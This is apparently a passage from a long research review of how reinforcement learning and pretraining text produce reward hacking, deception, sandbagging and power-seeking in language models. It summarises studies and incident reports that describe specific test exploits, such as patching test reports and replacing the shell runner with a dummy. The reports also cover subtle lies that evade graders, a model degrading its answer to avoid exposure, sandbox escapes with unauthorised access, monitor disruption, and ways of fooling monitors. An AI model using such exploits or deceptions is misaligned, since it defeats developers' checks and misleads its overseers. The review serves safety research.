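"Midnight" fits the natural gradient's prediction almost exactly. The rarer words took longer than the natural gradient predicts, though "copper" was still far quicker than the plain gradient predicts. "Tuesday" had reached 47.7 per cent when the run stopped at step 100. One likely reason for the extra delay is that each step used 128 stories, so at first "Tuesday" would have appeared in only about one step in five.

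Prime Intellect concludes that no hack is rare enough to be safe, but its data don't support a claim that strong. All its starting frequencies are multiples of 1 in 640, which suggests that it checked 640 stories and saw "Tuesday" once. The true frequency could easily be several times higher or lower. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that making a hack uncommon will be enough.

The starting rate is also only one influence on the delay. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) reports 325 training runs on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, using models of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Some models that hacked more often at the start took longer to reach 50 per cent. Making more attempts at each problem and putting the easy problems first both tended to make hacking take hold sooner. The researchers suggest that an easy-first order leaves the hard problems together at the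 end, where few honest successes compete with the hacks. They built a simulator to compare problem orders before training, and the four orders they chose using it delayed hacking by an average of 96.6 per cent compared with four ordinary ones. A developer could therefore nearly double the delay without changing the pretraining text, at least in models this small.

Competition from honest work can matter even more under the plain gradient. Mei and colleagues studied three actions with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1, which could stand for a hack, a good honest solution and a failed attempt. When the hack starts with a probability of 5 per cent and the honest solution with 1 per cent, training converges on the hack quickly. With the two probabilities swapped, training first moves towards the honest solution and takes more than 7,000 iterations to move away from it.

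That delay also slows the learning of rare, excellent solutions, so researchers are working to remove it. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) proposes an update that gives less weight to below-average actions and more to surprising successes. It escapes from the same bad start much faster. The proof covers tables of separate actions, and the paper gives a counterexample for models that share parameters between situations, as neural networks do. The method did, however, beat the plain gradient on a small neural network. An algorithm that is better at finding rare good solutions will probably be better at finding rare hacks too. A safety argument that relies on a long delay should therefore name the algorithm, and the developer should recheck the argument whenever the algorithm changes.

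### Hacks that never come up

The equations treat p as a smooth quantity, but training can directly reinforce only the attempts that the model makes. If a model hacks in 0.01 per cent of attempts, a run of a million attempts will contain about 100 hacks. If it hacks once in ten million attempts, the expected number is 0.1, and there is about a 90 per cent chance that the run contains no hacks to reinforce. This is the best argument that a data-level intervention could prevent reward hacking altogether, and it doesn't depend on good character surviving training.

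It is hard to base a safety case on a behaviour being too rare for reinforcement learning to reward, because confirming that it is so rare takes a very large number of attempts. If a developer checks 10,000 attempts and finds no hacks, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 0.03 per cent, which would give 300 hacks in a million attempts. The rate can also rise during training before the hack first appears. In the simulator that Deng and colleagues built, a rewarded hack on one problem can raise the chance of hacking on others, so a model could move from small, common cheats to ones it would never have tried at the start.

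There is decent evidence that earlier training affects which hacks a model finds. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave eight models an arithmetic puzzle and let them edit the code that checked the answer. Only two learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then fine-tuned the others on about 15,600 worked examples from a stronger model, 1.2 per cent of which cheated. After that, two of the larger models went from almost no cheating to peaks of 80 to 90 per cent during reinforcement learning, though Llama 3.1 8B still didn't cheat.

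The cheating examples got through the filter because it kept every example whose tests passed. One of the fine-tuned models went on to cheat almost entirely by rewriting the test, whereas a model trained only with reinforcement learning changed the puzzle's target number. So the examples seem to have affected how the model cheated, as well as making it more likely to cheat. But they demonstrated the exact exploit shortly before reinforcement learning. A forum discussion of cheating in a pretraining corpus would probably have a weaker effect.

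Some models fail to find hacks available to them. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit. Its researchers found it harder than they expected to produce hacking through reinforcement learning. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to carry a habit of hacking from one problem to the next.

### The argument that training will favour power

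Reward hacking is possible only when the scoring is flawed. The argument about power-seeking is more general, because power could help a model earn high reward even when the scoring is perfect.

*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alex Turner's thesis, credits Omohundro, Bostrom and Russell with the hypothesis that highly intelligent agents would tend to seek power whatever their final goals. Money, access and continued operation are useful for almost anything, so agents with very different goals would have reason to pursue them. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence. In Russell's example, even a robot that only wants to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee once it's off.

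*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Turner and colleagues, turns part of this into a theorem. A state's power is, roughly, the average value an agent could obtain from it across many possible reward functions. For example, an agent at a junction can go left to a single final state, in which it is shut down, or right to a room from which it can choose any of three final states. If each final state's reward is drawn at random from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the best. Going right is therefore optimal three times out of four, only because it leaves more options open. The theorem extends this symmetry argument to a wide class of environments.

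The theorem is sound, but it covers optimal policies under most possible reward functions. Developers don't choose reward functions at random, and training doesn't produce optimal policies. A further chapter of Turner's thesis adapts the theory to learned policies, which answers part of the objection. But developers still can't use a result about most reward functions to determine whether a particular set of coding tasks rewards power.

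*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) agrees that power is a convergent goal in some sense, but proves that neither power nor any other convergent goal gives a complete ranking of an agent's options. An agent choosing between money and access to a server, for example, might find that neither is better for nearly every purpose. The paper argues that the theory of convergent goals predicts more when an agent has a chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. If so, the theory may predict the behavior of today's models poorly and that of much more powerful systems better.

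Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, give an argument that doesn't depend on the theorem. Like Hubinger, they start from tasks that require an agent to acquire resources. If gathering resources is correlated with reward on enough of these tasks, training could reinforce it as a goal in its own right. This is the same mechanism as in the worked example, with extra access in place of the hack. A developer can look for it by checking whether attempts that gather more access score higher.

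### Whether a model pursues what earned the reward

Critics reply that reward is not the optimization target, because the update rule uses it only to determine how strongly an attempt changes the parameters. The model can learn without representing the reward or pursuing it. On this view, reward shapes context-dependent habits. For example, a coding model rewarded for getting round permission errors might learn to get round them without learning to seek reward.

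This is a good objection to inferring a motive directly from the formula, but it gives little reassurance about behaviour. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris point out that the rival theories share a justification, which is that an AI that wants reward, one with useful habits and one with some unrelated long-term goal could all behave in ways that score well in training. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that nearly identical training behaviour can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment, depending on the motive. It also notes that the behavioral selection model leaves out how an AI might change its own motives by reflecting on them.

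*Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses a toy model to examine when explicit reasoning about reward would beat ordinary skill. The two approaches have separate success rates, and learning in one environment can carry over to others. If reasoning about reward carries over well and ordinary skills don't, training ends up favouring reward-seeking once the environments are varied enough. The less likely the model was to reason this way at the start, the more variety this takes. But even an infinitely long run need not produce reward-seeking, since a model could in principle memorise a good action for every situation.

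The toy model depends on strong assumptions that its author has not yet tested. If it is roughly right, documents that make reward-seeking less likely at the start of training would increase the variety of environments needed to produce it, but developers who kept adding new environments would eventually reach that level.

The case for data-level work is stronger when two motives earn the same reward. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when fixed policies in a mixture tie for the highest reward, the plain gradient widens the lead of the one that started with the larger share. The natural gradient leaves their ratio unchanged. The starting shares matter in both cases, which supports Hubinger's case for alignment pretraining when a well-behaved character and a scheming one would score equally. If the schemer scores even slightly higher, that advantage accumulates throughout training, as in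 the worked example.

### Short tasks

Most training tasks are still fairly narrow. When a coding task ends, the tests run and the environment disappears, so the model gains nothing from resources it saved for later. Such training doesn't directly reward accumulating power over months. A comment under *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that an AI that cares about scoring well would probably have preferences more limited in time and resources than a schemer's, and would probably behave in deployment much as it did in training.

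This is a strong reason to doubt that current training rewards long-term plans for control, but a much weaker reason to expect good behaviour within a task, because a model doesn't need a long-term goal to behave badly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfigured test environment had left the internet open, although the prompt had told the models that they had no internet access. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models reasoned their way to the convenient belief that the systems were simulated, and that they were willing to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

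The objection will also weaken as tasks get longer. Ngo and colleagues expect goals with a broad scope to become more likely if developers train models directly on ambitious work such as scientific research or running an organisation. In that work, money and influence gained in the first week help in the tenth week.

### How imperfect grading rewards deception

A grader can only reward what it notices. Ngo and colleagues describe an experiment in which people scored a claw on how well it grabbed a ball. The claw learned to sit between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding the ball. It learned this without any awareness that it was misleading people. A language model with situational awareness, meaning that it can use knowledge about its own training and its graders, could mislead graders selectively and behave well wherever it expects a careful check.

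Punishing lies can make the problem worse. Suppose a model can't do a task. Admitting this earns a reward of 0, while claiming success earns 1 if the grader accepts the claim and −1 if it catches the lie. If the grader catches a fraction d of lies, lying earns 1 − 2d on average, which is more than admitting failure earns whenever the grader catches fewer than half.

If the grader catches 90 per cent of crude lies but only 20 per cent of subtle ones, crude lies earn −0.8 on average and subtle lies earn 0.6. Training will then remove the crude lies and reinforce the subtle ones, an effect Ngo and colleagues describe as "Penalizing misbehavior rewards subtle misbehavior." The developer will see fewer detected lies, just as they would if the model had become honest.

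If a developer raised the penalty from 1 to 4, subtle lies would earn nothing on average, but each false accusation would also punish an honest model four times as hard. The developer could instead reward the model for admitting failure, but that reward also needs a grader, which models can exploit too.

In February 2026, Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model was adding excessive disclaimers to game a reward meant to encourage honesty. The model was also writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments. This is good evidence that flawed grading shapes behaviour in a real training run, though habits this visible don't amount to a hidden plan. When the company later paused changes to its production environments for about a month, it flagged more than 10 per cent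 of the environments for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. Human reviewers had wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings.

Ordinary performance scores may not show that a model has learned to exploit loopholes in its training. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* used environments with deliberate loopholes. Models learned tricks such as appearing safe only in test-like situations and overstating how often their answers were correct. Their task scores sometimes held steady or improved as they learned these tricks.

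Filtering text does little to stop this mechanism. The model can learn which false claims succeed from the pattern of rewards, even if it has never read a document about deceiving graders. Filtering could make the model slower to try such claims, but false claims of success are ordinary enough that it would still make some in a million attempts.

The most worrying version is deceptive alignment, in which a model with a misaligned long-term goal behaves well in training because good scores make people more likely to deploy it and training less likely to change its goal. Ngo and colleagues argue that training would then reinforce the goal, since the goal led the model to behave well.

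This step is much more speculative than the earlier ones. The model must already have a long-term goal and know enough about its training to protect that goal. It must also divide its effort between strategy and the task, while a straightforwardly helpful model can put all its effort into the task, so training might favour the straightforward model. But if the effort put into strategy doesn't lower the reward, the update rule can't favour the straightforward model.

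### How much training is now reinforcement learning

These arguments matter more as developers do more reinforcement learning. In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* described spending on it as generally small compared with pretraining. SemiAnalysis' later article, *RL Environments and RL for Science*, says the labs had become intensely focused on scaling up reinforcement learning. It also says OpenAI used the same base model for o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series, so 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone.

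No public source seems to give a 2026 percentage for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Digital Applied's *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a vendor's blog post, claims that post-training now uses more compute than pretraining at frontier labs. Its clearest example is Cursor's Composer 1.5, for which reinforcement learning reportedly used more compute than pretraining the base model. This example and Cursor's figure of 85 per cent for Composer 2.5, which includes midtraining, are fair evidence that the share can exceed half. But Cursor builds one specialised product on other companies' base models, and a lab that pretrains its own may divide its compute quite differently. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 50 per cent by 2026 therefore remains unconfirmed for the largest developers.

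Even an exact percentage would depend on what the developer counted. Epoch AI, a research group, found that final training runs were a small share of research and development compute at OpenAI and two Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax. Most of the rest went to experiments and other work that doesn't directly train the released model.

For reward hacking, the number of attempts is a more useful figure than the share of compute used for reinforcement learning. A run of a million attempts will probably include any hack that the model tries more than once in a million attempts. With ten times as many attempts, training can reach hacks that are ten times rarer, whether or not pretraining compute has also increased. Longer tasks use more compute per attempt, so the same amount of compute allows fewer attempts. A developer who claims that a filter has made some hack too rare to matter should say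 how many attempts the model will make.

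## Reading the experiments in which reinforcement learning produced misaligned behaviour

The update rule explains why training would strengthen a reward hack, but not what else a model learns when hacking is rewarded. The model might pick up a few coding tricks, or it might start to behave badly in situations unrelated to code. Researchers call the second outcome emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow fault. In the best-known example, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then gave malicious advice and asserted that humans should be enslaved.

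Betley and colleagues trained models on example answers, so their result doesn't show that training with rewards has the same effect. If it does, rewarding a model for passing a flawed coding test could make it deceptive or power-seeking, even if its pretraining text had been cleaned.

### The UK AI Security Institute's replication

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that models that learned to hack the company's own training tasks became misaligned on unrelated tests. Outsiders couldn't repeat the experiment because Anthropic's training environments and Claude's weights are private. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, published by Golechha, Black and Bloom in March 2026, describes a version built from open models and tools. They did the work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI.

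The researchers trained four models: Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The tasks were competition programming problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5 per cent of them, so there were few honest successes to reward alongside the hacks. The researchers planted three loopholes. A model could return an object that counts as equal to anything, quit with a success code before the tests checked its answer, or add a file that changed the test report to "passed".

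In the prompted setting, the instructions described the hacks in plain English and told the model not to use them. In the synthetic-document setting, the prompt contained no hints, but the models had already trained on about 70,000 machine-written articles, papers and blog posts describing the hacks, then briefly on ordinary instruction examples. As a control, the researchers ran the same reinforcement learning with the loopholes closed, which let them separate the effects of learning to hack from those of coding practice in general.

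In the prompted setting, all four models learned to hack in most runs, despite the instruction not to. With documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack in each of their two runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did.

The researchers then gave the models four misalignment tests adapted from the Anthropic study. Two are sets of questions. The other two are scenarios, "monitor disruption" and "frame colleague", which test whether the model interferes with oversight or pins blame on a co-worker, respectively. The original graders had sometimes marked gibberish or evasive answers as misaligned, so the researchers used a stricter grader that looked for clear signs such as deliberate harm or strategic self-interest. The table gives the worst prompted run in the main results for three of the models, and every run in which the model learned to hack from documents alone.

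| Setting | Model | Overall misalignment | Frame colleague | Monitor disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Olmo 7B | 4.3% | 18% | 2% |
| Prompted | GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |
| Prompted | Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% | 7% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Documents | Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Documents | Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

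A further prompted run of Olmo 32B, with a different style of hint, reached 8.6 per cent overall.

The overall score for every run in the table equals the sum of the rates on the four tests divided by six. The Anthropic study had six tests, and the UK researchers dropped two that didn't suit open models, so the dropped tests seem to count as zeros. Dividing by four would raise every score by half, taking the first document-trained Olmo 7B run from 12.8 to about 19 per cent.

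Even then, the misalignment wouldn't be broad. In that run, the "frame colleague" scenario contributes 65 of the 77 points in the score, and the model gave misaligned answers to only 2.5 per cent of one set of questions and 5.5 per cent of the other. A model that frames a colleague in most attempts at one scenario has clearly learned something bad, but it is much less clear whether it has acquired a bad character.

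Olmo 32B provides stronger evidence than Olmo 7B that hacking caused the misalignment, although Olmo 7B had the highest score. Olmo 7B also drifted slightly towards misalignment when the loopholes were closed, which makes its overall rise harder to interpret. Olmo 32B had lower scores, but its overall rise was significantly larger than its control's. On frame colleague alone, both models exceeded their controls by a statistically significant margin.

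For most runs, the researchers hand-picked a checkpoint from just after hacking peaked, so the figures don't describe a typical moment in training. They also fine-tuned Olmo 32B on insecure code, an established way of producing emergent misalignment that Betley and colleagues had used on other models. This too had only a small effect, raising the model's overall score by about 4 points. Larger models or models with a firmer sense of their own identity might react more strongly, as Golechha and colleagues suggest.

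### What the documents contributed

The Olmo models learned about the hacks from text. When asked general questions about reward hacking, the document-trained models mentioned a planted hack 25–30 per cent of the time, compared with 0–7 per cent for the original models. Before reinforcement learning, the document-trained models occasionally used a hack on a coding problem without any hint, which the original models never did. This was extremely rare, but it meant that reinforcement learning could reward the hack. Removing descriptions of an exploit from the training text could therefore delay or prevent that hack, at least in a model that wouldn't discover it unaided.

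The documents also seem to have caused some misalignment directly. Before any reinforcement learning, Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B had significantly higher overall misalignment scores than the same models without the documents. The other two models showed no significant change, and MacDiarmid and colleagues had found no such effect in their own experiments. The documents described hacking without stressing any link to misalignment. Rewarded hacking can't explain the higher scores, because they appeared before reinforcement learning began, and GPT-OSS 120B never learned to hack in this setting.

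This result is evidence against the idea that models get only knowledge from text and learn bad behaviour from rewards. It probably exaggerates what a few bad documents would do in a real corpus, since the researchers trained on about 150 million tokens of synthetic documents with no ordinary text mixed in. They also compared each model with its original version, not with one trained on the same amount of unrelated synthetic text, so the extra training itself could have caused some of the rise. They measured the effect before reinforcement learning, so the result doesn't show whether it would survive that training.

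The reason the GPT-OSS models didn't learn to hack from documents is less clear. OpenAI had already post-trained them, whereas the Olmo models were trained on the documents straight after pretraining. OpenAI's training may have made the GPT-OSS models less likely to try hacks described in the documents. When a configuration mistake also put the hack descriptions in the prompt, both GPT-OSS models learned to hack.

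That accidental combination also produced the study's highest frame-colleague rate, 71 per cent, in an Olmo 7B run. But GPT-OSS 120B's overall misalignment fell significantly in the same setting, so learning to hack doesn't reliably make a model worse in other ways.

### Hacking learned from rewards alone

In both UK settings, the models were told about the hacks in advance. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, by contrast, Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5, the model that Cursor built on, without synthetic documents or hints. Most of their tasks were software engineering problems, with too many different flaws for memorising one trick to be enough.

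Both models learned to hack. They overwrote tests, printed expected answers that they had found in files, and did slow calculations before a timer started. The researchers had designed one group of problems so that no single exploit would work on all of them, but the models found one that did. They replaced the program that runs shell commands with a dummy that always reported success. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning before it hacked.

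The habit carried over to some new environments, including a chess test in which a model can cheat against a strong engine. It was weaker outside coding, and the models often gave up after one attempted exploit. On the misalignment tests from the Anthropic study, both models scored about zero before and after training, except that Kimi sometimes failed the monitor disruption test at both points. An automated audit of GPT-OSS found no significant difference either.

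So rewards alone can teach a model to hack, with no text planted for the purpose. The same 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model failed to learn from documents in the UK experiment but learned without them in this one, so the tasks and the training setup seem to have mattered more than the documents. Yudelson and Ivanov introduced their environments in stages to encourage exploration, and found that both models came across their first hacks fairly easily. A developer who had filtered descriptions of exploits out of midtraining could have seen the same outcome. Both models had presumably read plenty about software exploits in pretraining, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if such descriptions were missing from pretraining too.

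The same experiment weakens the next step in the argument, from hacking to general misalignment. Both models can develop emergent misalignment, since they did so when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad example answers. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking may lead a model to see it as a single trait, possibly one that belongs to a malicious character. A model that finds hacks by trial and error may learn only a set of techniques. This would fit the strong misalignment at Anthropic, the inconsistent results at the UK institute and the absence of misalignment in this experiment. But some prompted models in the UK study became more misaligned without any documents, so the explanation holds only if hints in a prompt can have the same effect.

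The training may also have been too short or poorly tuned. GPT-OSS began to produce random tokens late in its run, and although the researchers discarded that part, whatever caused the problem could have affected earlier checkpoints. They caution that their result is almost no evidence about whether reward hacking will lead to dangerous motives in future models.

One commenter on their post says several private attempts to produce emergent misalignment by rewarding hacks failed and were never published. If that's right, the effect is less reliable than the published results suggest.

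### Telling the model that a hack is allowed

Inoculation prompting is a way to stop hacking from spreading into other bad behaviour by telling the model during training that the hack is permitted. Golechha and colleagues think emergent misalignment arises when a model generalises from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model". A permitted hack is not disobedience, so the model has less reason to conclude that it is bad. The model still learns to hack, and may learn faster.

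Yudelson and Ivanov list inoculation prompting among three measures that worked in Anthropic's study. The UK researchers tried six versions of the prompt on Olmo 7B, including a request to hack, a statement that hacking was acceptable and a statement that hacking was misaligned. The model learned to hack with all six, soonest when asked to and latest when forbidden to.

If inoculation had worked, misalignment should have been lowest when the prompt allowed hacking, but the inoculation prompts produced the highest rates on the monitor disruption and frame colleague evaluations. These results aren't enough to conclude that the method backfires, because each prompt had only one run, most misalignment rates were low, and the researchers used a training setting that they later found tends to reduce emergent misalignment. The evidence is too weak for a developer to rely on inoculation for an open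 model or to rule it out.

Yudelson and Ivanov tried the reverse by warning the models, starting partway through training, in extravagant terms that hacking was evil and a sign of a broken model. Reward dropped briefly as the models obeyed, then recovered as they went back to hacking. If disobeying a moral instruction teaches a model that it is bad, the models' misalignment scores should have risen, but they hardly changed. The models never acknowledged the warning in the transcripts the researchers read, and they may have learned to ignore it.

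These experiments matter for data-level work because the documents a model is trained on could affect how it generalises from reward hacking. Golechha and colleagues speculate that weaker open models don't associate hacking with immorality as strongly as Claude does. Adding AI safety documents to midtraining might strengthen that association and so increase emergent misalignment. Filtering out discussions of reward hacking might also backfire. None of these studies tested either idea by changing the documents and then rewarding the same hacks.

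### How strong the evidence is for reward hacking

There is strong evidence that reinforcement learning produces reward hacking. Several teams have taken a model that rarely or never hacked, rewarded it on flawed tasks and seen the hacking rate rise. EleutherAI's researchers found that some models fail to discover the hacks, which limits how often hacking occurs but doesn't cast doubt on reinforcement learning as the cause.

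*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, extends the result beyond programming tests. It describes four training games, each with a different flaw:

- The model can earn reward by complying with a rule only in certain contexts.
- An automatic metric stands in for the quality of the answer.
- The model can alter the field that records its score.
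- The model assesses its own answers.

Models also learned to raise the metric by copying text, and to change the score field. The exploits transferred to other settings in limited ways, and they spread when researchers fine-tuned a second model on answers from one that had learned them. In several cases, an exploit was more persistent in a model that had learned it through reinforcement learning than in one that had copied it from examples. Developers who discover a hack late may therefore find it harder to train away than bad behaviour learned from text.

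Finished models also cheat. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026), a discussion of the findings, Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack one programming task in about 80 per cent of attempts once METR had made the task hard enough. Another agent, which was supposed to speed up a program, disabled the timer instead. Companies report much lower rates because cheating becomes this common only when a task is extremely hard or impossible.

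These observations show that the problem occurs in real products, but they are weaker evidence about its origin than the training experiments are. A finished model has been through every stage of training, and METR's tests don't separate the effects of those stages.

### Deception

There is good evidence of models lying to finish a task, but poor evidence of them lying to serve a longer plan. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents given hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them, or to appear to have done so. 80,000 Hours describes a model that obtained the answer key to its test and then made its answer worse, reasoning that a perfect score might expose it. It also quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 lied about completing an impossible programming task in 29 per cent of samples, compared with 7 per cent for its predecessor.

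Rewards are a plausible cause, since models in the ICML games learned to overstate their results. The rise between two OpenAI models is weaker evidence, because many things change from one model to the next.

Some runs in the UK study included a KL penalty, which discourages a model from moving far from its behaviour before reinforcement learning. With a higher penalty, models more often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem in their reasoning and then submitted a hack, even though the prompt told them to make their reasoning match their answer. Golechha and colleagues base this on only a few runs and don't claim to have established the cause.

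The hack had apparently become automatic, and the reasoning was left over from earlier training, which is a simpler explanation than concealment. When a reader deleted the reasoning from 20 samples by one of the released models, the model still hacked in all of them. Automatic hacking would still be a problem for a developer who monitors reasoning to catch cheating.

Many reward hacks are fairly easy to see in the model's reasoning. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), MIRI, a research institute concerned with catastrophic risk from AI, cites a finding that 72 per cent of reward hacking episodes included an explicit rationale, and notes that agents reason explicitly about fooling the grader. This makes hacks easier to catch, and it suggests that models often describe an exploit as a legitimate solution in their reasoning.

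There is much less evidence of lasting, strategic deception. When Anthropic monitored its Mythos 5.1 model, it found serious violations in fewer than 0.01 per cent of completions and no long-horizon strategic deception. It judged that the violations were aimed at finishing the user's task. However, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to state things it knew were false.

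Monitoring can miss a model that hides its plans well, so how reassuring this is depends on how well models can hide them. METR found that the most advanced models still needed to reason in natural language to do hard tasks, so they have to do much of their planning where monitors can read it, which makes their plans easier to detect. A METR researcher working inside Anthropic disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

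### Power-seeking

The experimental evidence for power-seeking is weak. The closest test in the UK study is monitor disruption, which occurred at a rate of 27 per cent in one prompted run of Olmo 32B. Interfering with a monitor in one scenario is very different from accumulating influence for later use. None of these training runs gave a model weeks of work in which extra money or access would help, so they couldn't have tested the argument that long tasks reward gaining power.

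METR knows of no deployed agent that has taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios, such as the staged tests in which Claude models resorted to blackmail. It based this view on company incident reports, published documents and its own evaluations, and gave little weight to staged demonstrations of misalignment.

Agents do take resources they weren't given when a task seems to need them. 80,000 Hours recounts a case in which METR told Opus 4.6 to use GPT-3.5 through a particular account, which turned out to have no credit. The model noted that the scorer checked only the output, then searched online for a free model and used that. METR takes this sort of motive seriously. It concluded that agents inside the four companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or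 permission, but that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation.

A model can do serious damage this way without wanting power for its own sake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately allowed it internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations. It was running without its usual cyber safeguards, and the task called for hacking, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use.

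Serious cases seem to be rare elsewhere. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, for signs that a model had reached the internet. Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. The review found four cases of unauthorised access to real systems, all already known to the company, and nothing else as severe. A search for internet access would miss a model that gathered power entirely inside a company's own network.

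METR's conclusion also has limits. Its assessment ended in mid-March 2026, before the tests of Mythos 5. Companies could redact information or withdraw silently, and METR acknowledges omitting some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported nor central to its assessment. Its finding is still the broadest evidence on motive, and it suggests that misbehaviour comes more from models going too far to finish a task than from models having ambitions of their own.

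Developers seem able to reduce this overreach. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that, in a sandbox Anthropic had deliberately weakened, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2 and 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5. Such a large drop suggests that training capable agents doesn't inevitably produce this behaviour. But the results don't show whether Anthropic achieved the drop by changing the rewards, the documents or something else, so they don't support either side's view of where misalignment starts.

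Some of the drop could also come from models recognising the test. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has said little about how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. In a small experiment by Golechha and colleagues, telling a misaligned Olmo 32B that it was being evaluated reduced its bad behaviour more than telling it to act ethically did. The rise in awareness looks too small to explain a twelvefold fall in violations, but the two figures come from different tests. To find out how much of the fall comes from models recognising the test, Anthropic would have to rerun the sandbox scenarios while suppressing the model's awareness that they are tests.

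## Tracing an observed failure to pretraining or to reinforcement learning

When a model misbehaves, its developer has to decide whether to change the pretraining text, the rewards or both. A transcript of the bad behaviour rarely shows which to change. A model that blackmails someone might be imitating a character from a novel or repeating a tactic that earned reward in a training task, and the transcript could look the same either way.

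### Five sources of misalignment

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the danger of Claude Mythos Preview taking harmful actions on its own, lists five ways a developer could train a misaligned model by accident. Two of them, direct and emergent misalignment, should leave signs in the post-training data that a monitor could find, but pretraining, proxy and deceptive misalignment might not. The last column of the table follows from what each data-level measure can change and is not part of Anthropic's scheme.

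| Source | What happens | Example | Data-level measures that could reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Training encourages a bad behaviour, and the model repeats it in similar situations | A model learns to hardcode test answers during reinforcement learning, then does it for users | Filtering could remove poisoned documents that plant a backdoor, but not a reward for hardcoding |
| Emergent | Post-training encourages a narrow fault, which spreads into different bad behaviour | A model trained to write insecure code starts giving malicious advice | Documents might change what the model infers from the fault, for better or worse |
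| Pretraining | Post-training fails to suppress a behaviour learned from text | Claude models resort to blackmail in a staged test | Filtering and alignment pretraining both address it directly |
| Proxy | Training examples that each look harmless add up to a bad lesson | Rewards for long-range planning lead to power-seeking | Very little, if the imbalance is in the post-training data |
| Deceptive | The model hides misaligned reasoning and deliberately produces harmless-looking data | A model behaves well in training to protect its own goal | Documents might make a scheming character less likely at the start, and filtering might remove knowledge of how monitoring works |

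One failure can have several sources. Early versions of Mythos Preview sometimes took reckless measures to finish hard tasks, such as searching a computer's running processes for login details. Anthropic thinks the main cause was accidental misgeneralisation, which is how proxy misalignment arises, but some similar behaviour had also earned reward in training. Anthropic responded by adding training tasks that penalise such behaviour and give no reward for finishing the job, so the model gains nothing by misbehaving more covertly.

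### Why Anthropic expects less harm from pretraining

Anthropic distinguishes coherent misalignment, where a single misaligned agent is behind most of the model's behaviour, from context-dependent misalignment, where the model behaves badly only in certain situations. It expects pretraining misalignment and proxy misalignment to be context-dependent, and sees no reason to expect either to be strategic or covert.

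A model that misbehaves only in rare contexts will miss most chances to do serious harm. It also can't easily take a small step in one session to prepare for a bigger one later. Behaviour left over from pretraining may never have come up in post-training, in which case the model was not trained to hide it. Bad behaviour that comes up in post-training and survives is more likely to be the careful kind that graders overlook. The blackmail is consistent with behaviour the models were not trained to hide, since they often wrote out their plans in their reasoning.

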